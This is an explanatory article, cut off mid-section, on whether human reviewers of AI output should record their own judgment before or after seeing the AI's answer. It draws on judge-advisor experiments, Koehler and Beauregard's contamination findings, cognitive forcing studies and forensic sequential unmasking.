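# When to Show Reviewers the AI's Answer: Order of Advice and Independent Human Judgment in Oversight

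## What an independent check is and how advice-taking is measured

Human review is one of the most common safeguards on AI systems. An AI system produces an answer, such as a diagnosis or computer code, and a person approves, corrects or rejects it before anyone acts on it. How well this safeguard works depends on the person's ability to catch the AI's mistakes, which may depend on when they see the AI's answer. Psychologists were studying how people use advice from other people long before AI systems gave advice. Most of the methods and many of the terms that researchers now apply to AI come from those experiments.

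Suppose a hospital has an AI system that reads chest scans, and a radiologist must sign off on every reading. The AI marks a scan as clear. In a judge-first order, the radiologist studies the scan and records a finding before she sees the AI's reading, and she can then revise her finding. In an AI-first order, she sees the AI's reading before she records anything. Researchers call this arrangement concurrent when the reading appears together with the scan. The hospital could also keep the two judgments separate, so that neither she nor the AI sees the other's answer, and have a rule or a second radiologist settle disagreements. Or it could change what the AI shows, for instance by having it mark a region worth a closer look without giving a verdict.

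The radiologist is the reviewer, the person who makes or approves the final judgment. She is an independent check on the AI if the process that produced an error does not also make her less likely to catch it. Whether a given order of advice keeps her independent is an empirical question, and it is harder to measure for some orders than for others.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most of what psychologists know about advice-taking comes from a design that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995. In it, one person, whom they called the judge, is responsible for a decision, and another, the advisor, only contributes an opinion. According to Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, they wanted to study this ordinary situation because it fitted neither research on group decisions, which mostly dealt with equal partners, nor research on individual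 decisions, which left other people out.

In a typical trial, the reviewer (whom psychologists call the judge) reads a question with a numerical answer, such as the distance between two cities, and writes down an initial estimate. The reviewer then sees the advisor's estimate, which was made without knowledge of the reviewer's, and gives a final estimate, which is the one that counts. Because the reviewer commits to a number before seeing the advice, the experimenter can attribute most of any change to the advice, although a second look at the question might shift an estimate a little by itself.

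In many of these studies no advisor is present, and Treffenstädt notes that the advice is often a computer-generated number or an estimate from an earlier experiment. This made it easy to replace the advisor with an AI, and studies that did so surged around 2020, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025). A recent study, *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), follows the usual pattern. Participants read a profile of a person, made a yes-or-no prediction and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, had to pick out the features the AI had highlighted (to prove they had read the explanation), and predicted again.

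For numerical estimates, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A reviewer who first estimates 60, sees advice of 100 and settles on 70 has moved 10 of the 40 points toward the advice, so the weight of the advice is 0.25. The weight is 0 if the reviewer ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it fully. *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) shows that 0.5 is the best weight when the reviewer and advisor are equally accurate and their errors are unbiased and independent. People usually give advice less weight than this, which psychologists call egocentric discounting.

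The measure is undefined when the advice equals the initial estimate, because the denominator is zero, even though hearing their own number repeated may well make reviewers surer of it. When the two are close, the measure can be extreme. A reviewer who starts at 98 and is advised 100 scores 2.5 by finishing at 103, and −0.5 by finishing at 97. Researchers usually trim such values, and setting the negative ones to zero raises the average weight.

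Different behavior can also produce the same average weight. Bednarik and Schultze cite experiments in which people chose one of the two estimates outright in close to half of all cases and averaged them in about a fifth. An average weight of 0.25 could therefore come from reviewers who each move a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from reviewers who ignore it three times out of four and adopt it completely the fourth time. This difference matters when reviewers approve an AI's work, because only the second habit lets the AI's mistakes through intact.

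The weight also does not show whether the reviewer was right to move. If the true value in the example was 62, she went from nearly right to 8 off, but if it was 95, she moved much too little. In a scan reading, the reviewer either keeps or changes a finding, so there is no distance to measure. For decisions of that kind, researchers count how often reviewers switch and check whether each switch was for the better.

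### When the AI goes first

Researchers cannot compute a weight of advice in the AI-first order because the reviewer gives no initial estimate. If she sees 100 and then writes 70, she may have thought 70 all along, moved a quarter of the way from 60, or moved halfway from 40, and the record would be the same in each case. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) makes the general point that researchers cannot separate reliance from what would have happened anyway unless they measure how people perform both before and after the AI's input.

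Researchers can compare groups by randomly assigning some participants to work unaided and others to see the AI's answer. If the unaided group averages 60 and the group that saw an AI answer of 100 averages 70, the advice moved the group's average about a quarter of the way from 60 to 100, but researchers can't tell which members it moved.

For yes-or-no judgments, the useful comparison splits accuracy by whether the AI was right. Suppose unaided radiologists get 80% of scans right where the AI is right and 65% where it is wrong, while radiologists who see the AI's reading get 92% and 45%. Seeing the reading raises accuracy by 12 points where the AI is right and lowers it by 20 where the AI is wrong. If the AI is right nine times in ten, overall accuracy rises by almost 9 points, even though the radiologists have become a much worse check on the AI. The comparison has to use the same scans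 for both groups, because scans the AI gets wrong may also be hard for people, and a low score on them need not come from the AI's influence.

Such comparisons are scarce. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI when they should have. Twenty had participants judge first and revise afterwards, and only four used a concurrent design, some of them alongside the judge-first one. Judging first makes sense because the finer measures need an initial answer, but it means that much of the evidence on how people rely on AI comes from a single order. Twenty of the 22 studies also used lay participants, and seven used a simulated AI, so it is unclear how far their results apply to radiologists. In addition, participants who know that they will receive advice and a chance to revise may treat their initial estimate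 as a rough draft.

### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance is accepting wrong AI advice, and underreliance is rejecting right AI advice. The definitions look simple until one asks what the reviewer thought beforehand. Where the initial judgment and the AI's answer differ and one of them is right, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) distinguishes four outcomes:

| Reviewer's first answer | AI's answer | Reviewer's final answer | Outcome |
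|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Incorrect self-reliance (underreliance) |

When a reviewer's first answer matches the AI's, nobody can infer reliance from the outcome. A radiologist who missed a tumour before seeing that the AI had missed it too did not take the error from the AI. The older definition, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, still counts her as overreliant because her final answer matches wrong advice. Only this looser count is available in the AI-first order. A study that reports less overreliance in one order than in another may therefore have applied a different definition to each, which is worth checking.

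Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that researchers can draw opposite conclusions about reliance from the same experiments. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they follow the AI too seldom. But when researchers count the mistakes, they find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow it too often. Guo and colleagues propose defining reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when the two disagree. Overreliance is a higher probability than that of a rational decision-maker with the same information, and underreliance is a lower one. They separate the loss from following the AI at the wrong rate from the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

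Suppose a reviewer and an AI disagree on a set of yes-or-no cases, the AI is right in 70% of them, and nothing in the cases helps the reviewer tell which. Her best strategy is to follow the AI every time, which makes her right 70% of the time. A case-by-case count would show her overrelying on the AI in the other 30%. If she instead followed the AI in a random 70% of the cases, she would accept its wrong answer in only 21% of them, but she would be right only 58% of the time. A fall in overreliance is therefore an improvement only if the reviewer is getting better at telling when the AI is wrong, or if wrong approvals do much more harm than wrong rejections, as they often do in medicine and security.

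Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system's output instead of weighing the evidence oneself. It is one possible cause of overreliance, but a count of accepted errors does not establish it, because a reviewer may accept a wrong answer after considering it carefully. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites work by Parasuraman and Manzey that found the bias in both experts and novices and found that it resists training. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias and requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to stay aware of it.

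### Two senses of independence

People who ask for an "independent" review of an AI's work may mean procedural independence, where the reviewer has not seen the AI's answer, or statistical independence, where the reviewer is no more likely to err on cases the AI gets wrong than on other cases. A hospital can arrange procedural independence by hiding the AI's answer on the reviewer's screen, but it can establish statistical independence only by counting errors.

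In a hypothetical example, an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer who misses 30% of those errors lets 30 through. If seeing the AI's answer first raises her miss rate to 60%, she lets 60 through, twice as many, even though the AI is no less accurate.

Miss rates of this size occur in practice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately falsified some of the ratings. Counting a low agreement score as a catch, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. At those rates, the reviewer in the invented case would miss 56 of the 100 errors and object to 90 of the 900 good answers, so only about a third of the objections would be justified. The experts also did not always act on the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's output contained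 a planted error, and 17% where it was correct.

Ghanem gives statistical independence a formula, adapted from older work on software reliability. The probability that an error gets past both AI and reviewer is

P(escape) = E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t)

where b is the AI's chance of making an error on a given case, t is the reviewer's chance of missing that error if it is there, E is the average over all cases, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the AI's difficult cases tend also to be the reviewer's. Let the AI err in 10% of cases and let the reviewer miss 30% of errors in general. Independence then predicts that 3% of all cases end in an error that slips through. If she misses 60% of the AI's own errors, the true figure is 6%, and the covariance supplies the other 3 points. Ghanem also divides the observed rate by the predicted one, which here gives 2; a ratio of 1 would mean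 independence.

The doubling in this second calculation can occur without any influence from the AI. The reviewer may never have seen its answers and may simply find the same scans difficult. Changing the order of advice can remove errors that she picks up from the AI, but not those she would have made anyway, and the ratio doesn't separate the two. The ratio can also fail to show the AI's influence. If testers plant their comparison errors in answers that the reviewer also sees first, seeing those answers may raise her miss rate on planted and genuine errors alike. The ratio would then stay near 1 even if twice as many errors passed. Detecting this requires measuring how she performs with the AI's answers hidden. Ghanem argues that a person who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, but offers this as a hypothesis to test, with no measurements yet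 to support it.

There is much stronger evidence that procedural independence does not guarantee statistical independence. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* is the classic demonstration. In the 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides when to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson then ran a million tests on every version. Each program passed more than 99% of the tests, but two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of them. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates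 would have led to about 126 such tests.

The shared mistakes were ordinary human oversights. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer remembered the case where the angle between them is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. The programmers had not copied from one another, and each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

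Ghanem applies the same point to organisations. A long-standing standard for software verification defines an independent verifier as one that is technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Two companies can meet this definition and still miss the same errors because they license the same AI model. Statistical independence depends on both the reviewer and the system being reviewed, so the same radiologist may be a good check on one AI system and a poor one on another.

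Shared difficulty is a particular concern in scalable oversight, the search for ways for people, often with AI help, to supervise AI systems whose work they could not fully check alone. The work may be a long chain of actions by an AI agent, a system that carries out a task step by step with little supervision. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who checked an agent's work from a detailed display of its steps missed small errors with large consequences. A redesigned display made participants faster at finding errors and more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Someone reviewing work beyond her own ability may also have no first answer worth recording, unlike a radiologist, who can read the scan before the AI does.

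## The case for judging before seeing the AI's answer

The case for judging first rests largely on the record it creates. If a radiologist records her finding before she sees the AI's reading, that reading cannot have influenced it. She may still change her mind afterwards, and sometimes she should, but the hospital will then have both her original finding and the change.

When a radiologist records her reading before seeing the AI's, the hospital can see where the two disagree, and those scans are good places to look for errors. If she sees the AI's answer first, an approved reading looks the same whether she studied the scan for five minutes or glanced at the answer and clicked. Suppose the AI wrongly marks 100 of 1,000 scans as clear or not clear, the radiologist alone would get 15% wrong, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 220 scans, with the AI wrong on 85 and the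 radiologist wrong on 135. A second look at those 220 gives the hospital a chance to correct 85 of the AI's 100 errors. Comparing the two readings won't reveal the other 15, because the radiologist makes the same mistake on them.

Judging first also lets the hospital measure how accurate its radiologists are without the AI. When a biopsy or a later scan settles a case, the hospital can compare the result with the radiologist's first finding. It can then track whether her first findings are getting worse and how often she abandons a correct one after seeing the AI's reading. A hospital that shows the AI's reading first can't learn any of this unless it has its radiologists read some scans unaided.

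Hiding the AI's answer until a reviewer has made her own judgment is worthwhile only if, after seeing the answer, she couldn't put it out of her mind and report what she would have said without it. Some of the most direct evidence that people can't do this comes from an experiment about historical dates.

### Koehler and Beauregard's experiments

Koehler and Beauregard (2006), in *Illusion of Confirmation from Exposure to Another's Hypothesis*, asked students at the University of Waterloo in Canada to guess the years of 100 historical events, from Nero becoming emperor of Rome in 54 to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. Each student also saw another student's guess, which served as the advice, either before guessing (the "exposed" students) or afterwards (the "unexposed" students).

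The experiments tested two accounts of how advice affects people's estimates. On the informational account, people form their own estimate and then deliberately combine it with the advice. On the contamination account, the advice also shifts what they believe is their own estimate, without their being fully aware of it. Both accounts predict that students exposed to the advice will guess closer to it, so the guesses alone can't show which account is right.

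Koehler and Beauregard therefore also measured how much the students trusted the advice. A computer drew an interval around the advisor's guess, and the students gave the probability that the true year fell inside it. The interval was wider for older dates, running from 1910 to 1930 for a guess of 1920 and from 1460 to 1580 for a guess of 1520. By the time they answered, both groups had the same information, the advisor's guess and their own knowledge of the event, so on the informational account they should have been equally confident in the advice. The contamination account predicts more confidence among the exposed students, because the advice has pulled their own estimates closer to it.

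The first experiment had 120 students in 40 groups of three, each with one advisor, one exposed student and one unexposed student. The median distance from the advisor's guess was 10 years for exposed students and 50 years for unexposed students. On average, exposed students gave the intervals a 53.1% chance of containing the true year, and unexposed students gave them 48.1%. Only 18.5% of the intervals contained it, so both groups were far too confident.

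In the second experiment, 151 students all saw the guesses of one advisor of middling accuracy. The median distances were almost the same as before (10 and 51 years), and the exposed students were again more confident (54.3% against 50.9%). About half of the exposed students also rated, from 0 to 10, how far the advice had influenced each guess. Their most common rating was 10, so they often knew they were using it. Having to rate the influence made no significant difference to their guesses or their confidence.

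In the third experiment, all 88 students gave an "own" estimate for each judgment and then a "final" one, in which they could use the advice. The unexposed students gave their own estimate before seeing the advice. The exposed students saw the advice first and were told to give the guess they would have made without it.

| | Exposed students | Unexposed students |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate, median distance from the advice | 20 years | 55 years |
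| Final estimate, median distance from the advice | 12 years | 21 years |
| Average confidence in the advice | 54.4% | 48.8% |

The students who had seen the advice could not follow the instruction to judge independently. The guesses they offered as independent were about as close to the advice as the final estimates of students who had openly used it.

This explains why the exposed students trusted the advice more. When two people reach similar answers separately, each has some reason to think the other is right. The exposed students saw that their own estimates were close to the advisor's and became more confident, although the advice had partly produced the agreement. Koehler and Beauregard call this the illusion of confirmation. In a regression, seeing the advice first raised confidence by 5.5 percentage points. When the regression also included the distance between the student's own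 estimate and the advice, the effect fell to 0.3 points and was no longer significant. This fits the contamination account well but doesn't prove it, because nobody randomly assigned those distances.

Koehler and Beauregard also checked two other explanations and found support for neither. The first was that showing the advice first made it look as if the experimenters endorsed it. In the third experiment, however, both groups had a chance to use the advice before they rated it, and the difference in confidence remained. The second was that people give more weight to whatever they see first. That would lead exposed students to put less weight on their own estimates than unexposed students did, but in their final estimates they put slightly more (0.68 versus 0.62), and the difference was not significant.

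These similar weights mean that the exposed students used the advice twice. Suppose a student would have guessed 1800 unaided, and the advice is 1900. If she guesses first and gives the advice a weight of 0.38, she finishes at 1838. If she sees the advice first and it pulls her "own" estimate to 1860, a further weight of 0.32 takes her to about 1873. That is only 13 years from the estimate she reported as her own, but 73 years from what she would have guessed unaided.

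The effect on the students' own estimates was large, but the effect on confidence was only 3 to 6 points. The students knew little about many of the events, whereas a radiologist has a scan in front of her and years of practice. Koehler and Beauregard did not compare the groups' accuracy, so the experiments don't show that seeing advice first makes people less accurate. They pointed out that contamination might even help, because people usually give advice too little weight. Later experiments by Rader, Soll and Larrick found that people moved away from advice they had seen first. But a reviewer's job is to catch errors, and someone who mistakes the AI's error for her own view is less likely to catch it, especially if the apparent agreement makes her more confident.

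The experiments also suggest that telling reviewers to ignore the AI's answer is a poor substitute for hiding it. Koehler and Beauregard cite earlier work in which neither warnings nor payments for accuracy removed anchoring, the tendency to make estimates closer to a number seen earlier. In another study they cite, experimenters told participants that the answers on a list were wrong, but reading the list still made participants give those answers more often and more confidently.

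### Judging first with an AI

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen tested the judge-first order with advice from a statistical model. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and gave each 40 profiles. In one setting, 1,156 participants estimated the chance that a criminal defendant released before trial would be rearrested or miss a court date. In the other, 732 estimated the chance that a borrower would default on a loan.

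Some participants worked unaided. A second group saw the model's prediction with the profile. A third made a prediction first, then saw the model's and predicted again. Other groups received the model's prediction as a pre-filled answer, with an explanation, or with feedback on how each case had turned out. Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect prediction scores 1, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.75.

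| | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Model's prediction shown with the profile | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Judge-first, initial prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| Judge-first, final prediction | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

In both settings, people's final predictions were most accurate when they judged first, though still less accurate than the model's alone. The improvement over showing the model's prediction with the profile was statistically significant but small, about what Green and Chen would have expected from a model 1% more accurate.

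The initial predictions are more surprising. Participants made them without seeing the model's prediction for that case, yet they were clearly more accurate than the unaided group and almost as accurate as people who could see the prediction. Green and Chen think participants had learned from seeing the model's predictions on earlier cases. Part of what they learned may have been how common the outcome was, since always answering 30% would have scored about 0.78 for defendants. This learning complicates the claim that first answers show how good reviewers are without the AI. A hospital that logs its radiologists' first findings is measuring people who see the AI's readings every day, and their findings may come to resemble the AI's even when its readings are hidden.

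Judging first did not make participants better at telling when to trust the model. They could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the model's in any arrangement, and in the judge-first group, those who had seen the model perform better tended to rate it as less accurate. But judging first did reduce a racial disparity. When participants saw the prediction with the profile, their estimates relative to the model's were 2.3 percentage points higher for Black defendants than for white ones. The gap was 0.6 points in the judge-first group.

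*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) treated asking people to decide before seeing the AI's answer as one of several cognitive forcing functions, which are steps that make people think harder when they make a decision. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. The study's 199 participants, recruited from Mechanical Turk, looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates.

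In the ordinary designs, participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. One version also showed a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. In the three forcing designs, participants either decided before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another group had no AI.

When the AI was wrong, participants in the ordinary designs picked the right ingredient to remove in only 8% of cases, compared with 27% in the forcing designs and 49% without AI. They followed the AI's wrong choice 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% in the forcing designs. Over all questions, participants were right 57% of the time in the forcing designs and 56% in the ordinary ones, so forcing brought no overall gain. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered success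 on the other three quarters from about 72% to about 67%, because participants made less use of the AI's good suggestions.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the judge-first order than its frequent citation might suggest. Buçinca and colleagues pooled the three forcing designs and found no significant differences among them, so the improvement could just as well have come from the extra time or effort as from recording an answer first. The experiment was also too small to rule out real differences, with a few hundred participants spread over many designs. Participants in the forcing designs were still much worse at spotting the AI's mistakes than people who had no AI.

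Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones, at 2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less willing to use them, but these differences were not significant. Across all the designs with AI, people caught the AI's mistakes most often with the designs they liked and trusted least, which may make it hard to persuade staff to use those designs. The dislike came mainly from people who enjoy mental effort, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. This group also gained more. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers with both ingredients right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the other participants it rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only on cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

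In these early studies, Green and Chen's participants saw a single percentage from a statistical model, Buçinca and colleagues simulated the AI, and neither group of participants had professional training in the task. Researchers have since applied forcing functions to work with generative AI. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies them to the plans behind AI-assisted writing, and warns that too much friction can overload people and make their work worse. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) lists extra time and lower trust among the known drawbacks of forcing designs.

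### Linear sequential unmasking

Forensic scientists developed a judge-first procedure for a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner compares a print from a crime scene (the trace evidence), which is often smudged or partial, with a clean print from a suspect (the reference sample). If the examiner studies the suspect's print first, she may see its features in the crime-scene print and then count them as evidence of a match.

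In *Sequential Unmasking* (2008), Krane and colleagues proposed that DNA examiners analyse and document the trace evidence before they see the reference sample. Examiners can then change their analysis without limit, provided they document the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner objected in *Context Management Toolbox* (2015) that documenting a biased change makes it easier to spot but does not prevent it. Their version, linear sequential unmasking, keeps the order but limits the changes. For example, a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete any.

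In the most developed version, the examiner rates her confidence in each part of her analysis before she sees the reference sample. She can then revise the parts she marked as uncertain. If she wants to change a part she marked as certain, another examiner reviews it blind, or the laboratory forbids the change. When a trace has many uncertain features, the laboratory can have several examiners study it before anyone sees the suspect's print. A hospital could adapt this by asking the radiologist how sure she is of each finding before she sees the AI's reading. If she then abandons a finding she had called certain, the scan would go to a colleague.

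Dror and colleagues report no test of these rules. They do cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made an erroneous identification had made substantial revisions after seeing the reference print. There is more evidence for the bias itself. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) describes an early study in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The 2025 experiment found a similar effect with advice from software. The researchers assigned similarity scores at random and presented them as the output of face recognition software, and the scores changed how alike people thought two faces looked.

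The same reasoning applies when one examiner verifies another's work. *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025) describes an Oregon firearms case in which a second examiner knew the first one's conclusions before confirming them. In April 2024 the court barred the prosecution from telling the jury about the verification, because the second examiner's prior knowledge gave reason to doubt its value. A radiologist who signs off on an AI's reading after seeing it is in much the same position.

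The US National Commission on Forensic Science took the view that laboratories should never show analysts task-irrelevant facts, such as a suspect's criminal record. But an examiner needs the reference sample to make the comparison, so the procedure only delays it. The AI's answer is more like the reference sample, since a hospital that hid it permanently would lose the benefit of the advice.

Dror and colleagues acknowledge that a strict limit on revisions could stop an examiner from correcting an oversight that the reference sample brought to her attention. This matters even more with an AI, because hospitals use it partly to catch what radiologists miss. Referring a change of mind to a colleague preserves the correction but takes up the colleague's time. Practitioners have also questioned whether the procedure is worth the effort. An examiner who works alone may have nobody to hold back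 the case file for her.

A further objection concerns what the reviewer should see before she records a judgment. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (2024) explains that a later version of the method, broadened to cover any forensic task, puts the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information first. These criteria can conflict. Freeman and Strömmer (2021) give the example of George Floyd, who died after a police officer knelt on his neck for nine minutes. To avoid bias, the pathologist declined to watch the video of the restraint before the autopsy. The autopsy found heart disease and fentanyl but no obvious airway injury. Freeman and Strömmer argue that the circumstances of a sudden death in custody are an essential starting point and should never be withheld. The proponents of the broader method had themselves cited the case as one where withholding information could impede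 an investigation.

Freeman and Strömmer suggest deciding what to withhold by imagining the same events with different people. If a large Black man had knelt on the neck of a slight white woman, her death would presumably have counted as a homicide, and her prescribed fentanyl would hardly have counted as a cause. The details that change, such as race, police employment and the legality of the drug, should not affect the finding and are the most likely to bias it. The restraint stays the same in both versions, and the pathologist needs to know about it from the start. A radiologist may likewise need the patient's symptoms and earlier scans to make sense of a new one, so a hospital that delays showing the AI's reading has no reason to delay those as well.

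## The case for showing the AI's answer from the start

A radiologist who has recorded a finding may keep it even when the AI disagrees and is right. In the earlier example, the radiologist and the AI disagreed on 220 of 1,000 scans, and the AI was right on 135 of them. Suppose she keeps her own finding in 70% of the disagreements and cannot tell which ones to give up. She would then misread about 135 scans in all, only slightly fewer than the 150 she would misread alone and about a third more than the AI's 100.

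The case for showing a reviewer the AI's answer from the start is that she would use it better if she had no position of her own to defend. This argument is more about the accuracy of her readings than about checking the AI. Someone who makes it can agree that judging first creates a useful record, but reply that patients benefit from correct readings rather than from the record.

### Egocentric discounting

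The evidence that people cling to their first views comes from judge-advisor experiments. In *Taking Advice* (1997), Harvey and Fischer gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a judgment task and then offered them advice. Participants moved only about 20–30% of the way toward it. They took more advice from people with more experience than they had, which suggests they wanted to be accurate, but even experienced participants took some advice from novices. Experienced participants also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments, and Harvey and Fischer thought they did so to share responsibility for serious mistakes.

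Yaniv (2004, *Receiving Other People's Advice*) asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and then showed them another student's guess for each. The advisors were about as accurate as the students, so the students should have moved roughly halfway toward the advice. Their average weight of advice, the fraction of the distance they moved, was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.5. Using the true dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weights would have averaged 0.44.

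This discounting reduced the students' accuracy only slightly. The advice reduced their average error from 56.2 years to 44.8. Giving it an extra 0.17 of weight on every question would have reduced the error by only another 3–6%, which was not statistically significant. Yaniv concluded that considering a second opinion at all matters more than weighting it exactly.

In a second experiment, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the student's first guess. The more knowledgeable half of the students gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own guess and 0.17 to advice far from it, while the other half moved roughly halfway toward the advice at every distance. When a reviewer and an AI disagree widely, the reviewer may have missed something important, or the AI may have made a serious mistake. Discounting the AI's answer helps only in the second case. People may be able to tell the two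 cases apart to some degree. In a third experiment, a computer created the advice by moving the student's guess a fixed number of years earlier or later, and students gave more weight to advice that pointed toward the true date than away from it.

People treat several advisors in much the same way. In *Using Advice from Multiple Sources to Revise and Improve Judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky showed students two, four or eight other opinions. The students largely ignored the opinions furthest from their own, but would have been more accurate if they had ignored those furthest from the group's consensus.

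Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found an average weight of advice of 0.39. The average was 0.32 when the advisor's description suggested poor advice, 0.37 when it was neutral, and 0.48 when it suggested good advice. The advice's actual accuracy did not independently predict how much people used it. Bailey and colleagues also found signs that studies with low weights were missing from the literature, so the true average may be lower.

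The advisor in most of these studies was another person, but Yaniv describes an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which people gave their own forecasts about twice the weight of a statistical one. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) cites some research in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, and other research in which they preferred an algorithm's advice. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (2000), Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form opinions of an advisor quickly, and suggested that advisors lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. The judge-first order could therefore get worse over time, because a radiologist who wrongly believes she was right in most of her disagreements with the AI may stop listening to it.

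All these weights were measured when people made their own judgment before seeing the advice. They show that people underuse advice after forming a view, but not that people would use it better if they saw it first.

### How much weight an AI's answer deserves

A weight of 0.27 is a small mistake when the advisor is a fellow student and can be a large one when the advisor is much more accurate than the reviewer. Bednarik and Schultze worked out the best weight for two people, or a person and a machine, whose errors are independent and average out to zero:

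best weight of advice = reviewer's error variance / (reviewer's error variance + advisor's error variance)

If the reviewer's error variance (her average squared error) is three times the AI's, she should give the AI's answer a weight of 0.75. The table uses their model to show how much each way of using the advice would reduce her typical error (the square root of the variance).

| AI's error variance, relative to the reviewer's | Best weight | Reduction at weight 0.27 | Reduction from averaging | Reduction from adopting the AI's answer | Reduction at best weight |
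|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 22% | 29% | 0% | 29% |
| One third | 0.75 | 25% | 42% | 42% | 50% |
| One tenth | 0.91 | 27% | 48% | 68% | 70% |

A reviewer who discounts advice gains little from a better AI. In the bottom row, even the weight of 0.48 that people give to advisors described as good would reduce her error by only 46%, when a 70% reduction was possible. That row also weakens the case for having a human reviewer, because adopting the AI's answer outright achieves almost all of the possible improvement.

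Reviewers rarely know exactly how much better or worse the AI is, so Bednarik and Schultze also examined what happens when reviewers misjudge the difference. Weighting by perceived accuracy still beats averaging if the difference in ability is at least moderate and the reviewer has a rough idea of it. For example, if her typical error is 50% larger than the advisor's, she can over- or underestimate the ratio of their variances by half and still do better than by averaging. Averaging is safer when reviewer and advisor are about equally good or the difference is hard to detect.

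Choosing one answer outright is riskier than weighting the two, and does better only when one side is far more accurate and the reviewer recognises this but badly underestimates the difference. Suppose the AI's variance is a tenth of the reviewer's and she thinks it is about a third. Weighting would then reduce her error by 66% and choosing the AI's answer by 68%. But if she wrongly thinks she is slightly better than the AI, choosing leaves her with her own answer, while weighting still reduces her error by about 45%. Bednarik and Schultze also considered a mixed strategy, in which people average until one side seems three times as accurate as the other and then choose. Weighting also beat this strategy in a wide range of situations, because people who misjudge the difference sometimes switch to the wrong answer.

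A radiologist deciding whether a scan is clear can average her answer with the AI's only if both give probabilities. Otherwise she has to choose between them. The calculations also assume that her errors and the AI's are independent and unbiased, so an AI that tends to make the same mistakes as she does would help less than the table suggests. They also assume that the AI hasn't influenced her estimate. If it has, she counts the AI's answer twice, like the exposed students in Koehler and Beauregard's experiments. In principle, then, the best procedure is to judge first and combine the answers properly afterwards. The case for showing the AI's answer from the start depends on people being bad at combining them.

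### Why people discount advice

The best remedy for discounting advice depends on why people do it. Yaniv and Kleinberger attributed it to people knowing the reasons for their own opinions but not for their advisor's. If so, explanations from the AI might help more than changing when reviewers see its answer. If people anchor on their first estimate or feel committed to it, it would be better not to ask for one. If people think they are better than their advisors, reviewers may need to see their own track records.

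Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, tested these explanations by misleading participants about which answer was their own. Participants recruited online estimated life expectancy in eight countries. They then saw each of their answers again, next to advice presented as another participant's answer, and could revise. On one or two questions, the experimenters secretly showed them a false number as their own earlier answer and their real earlier answer as the advice.

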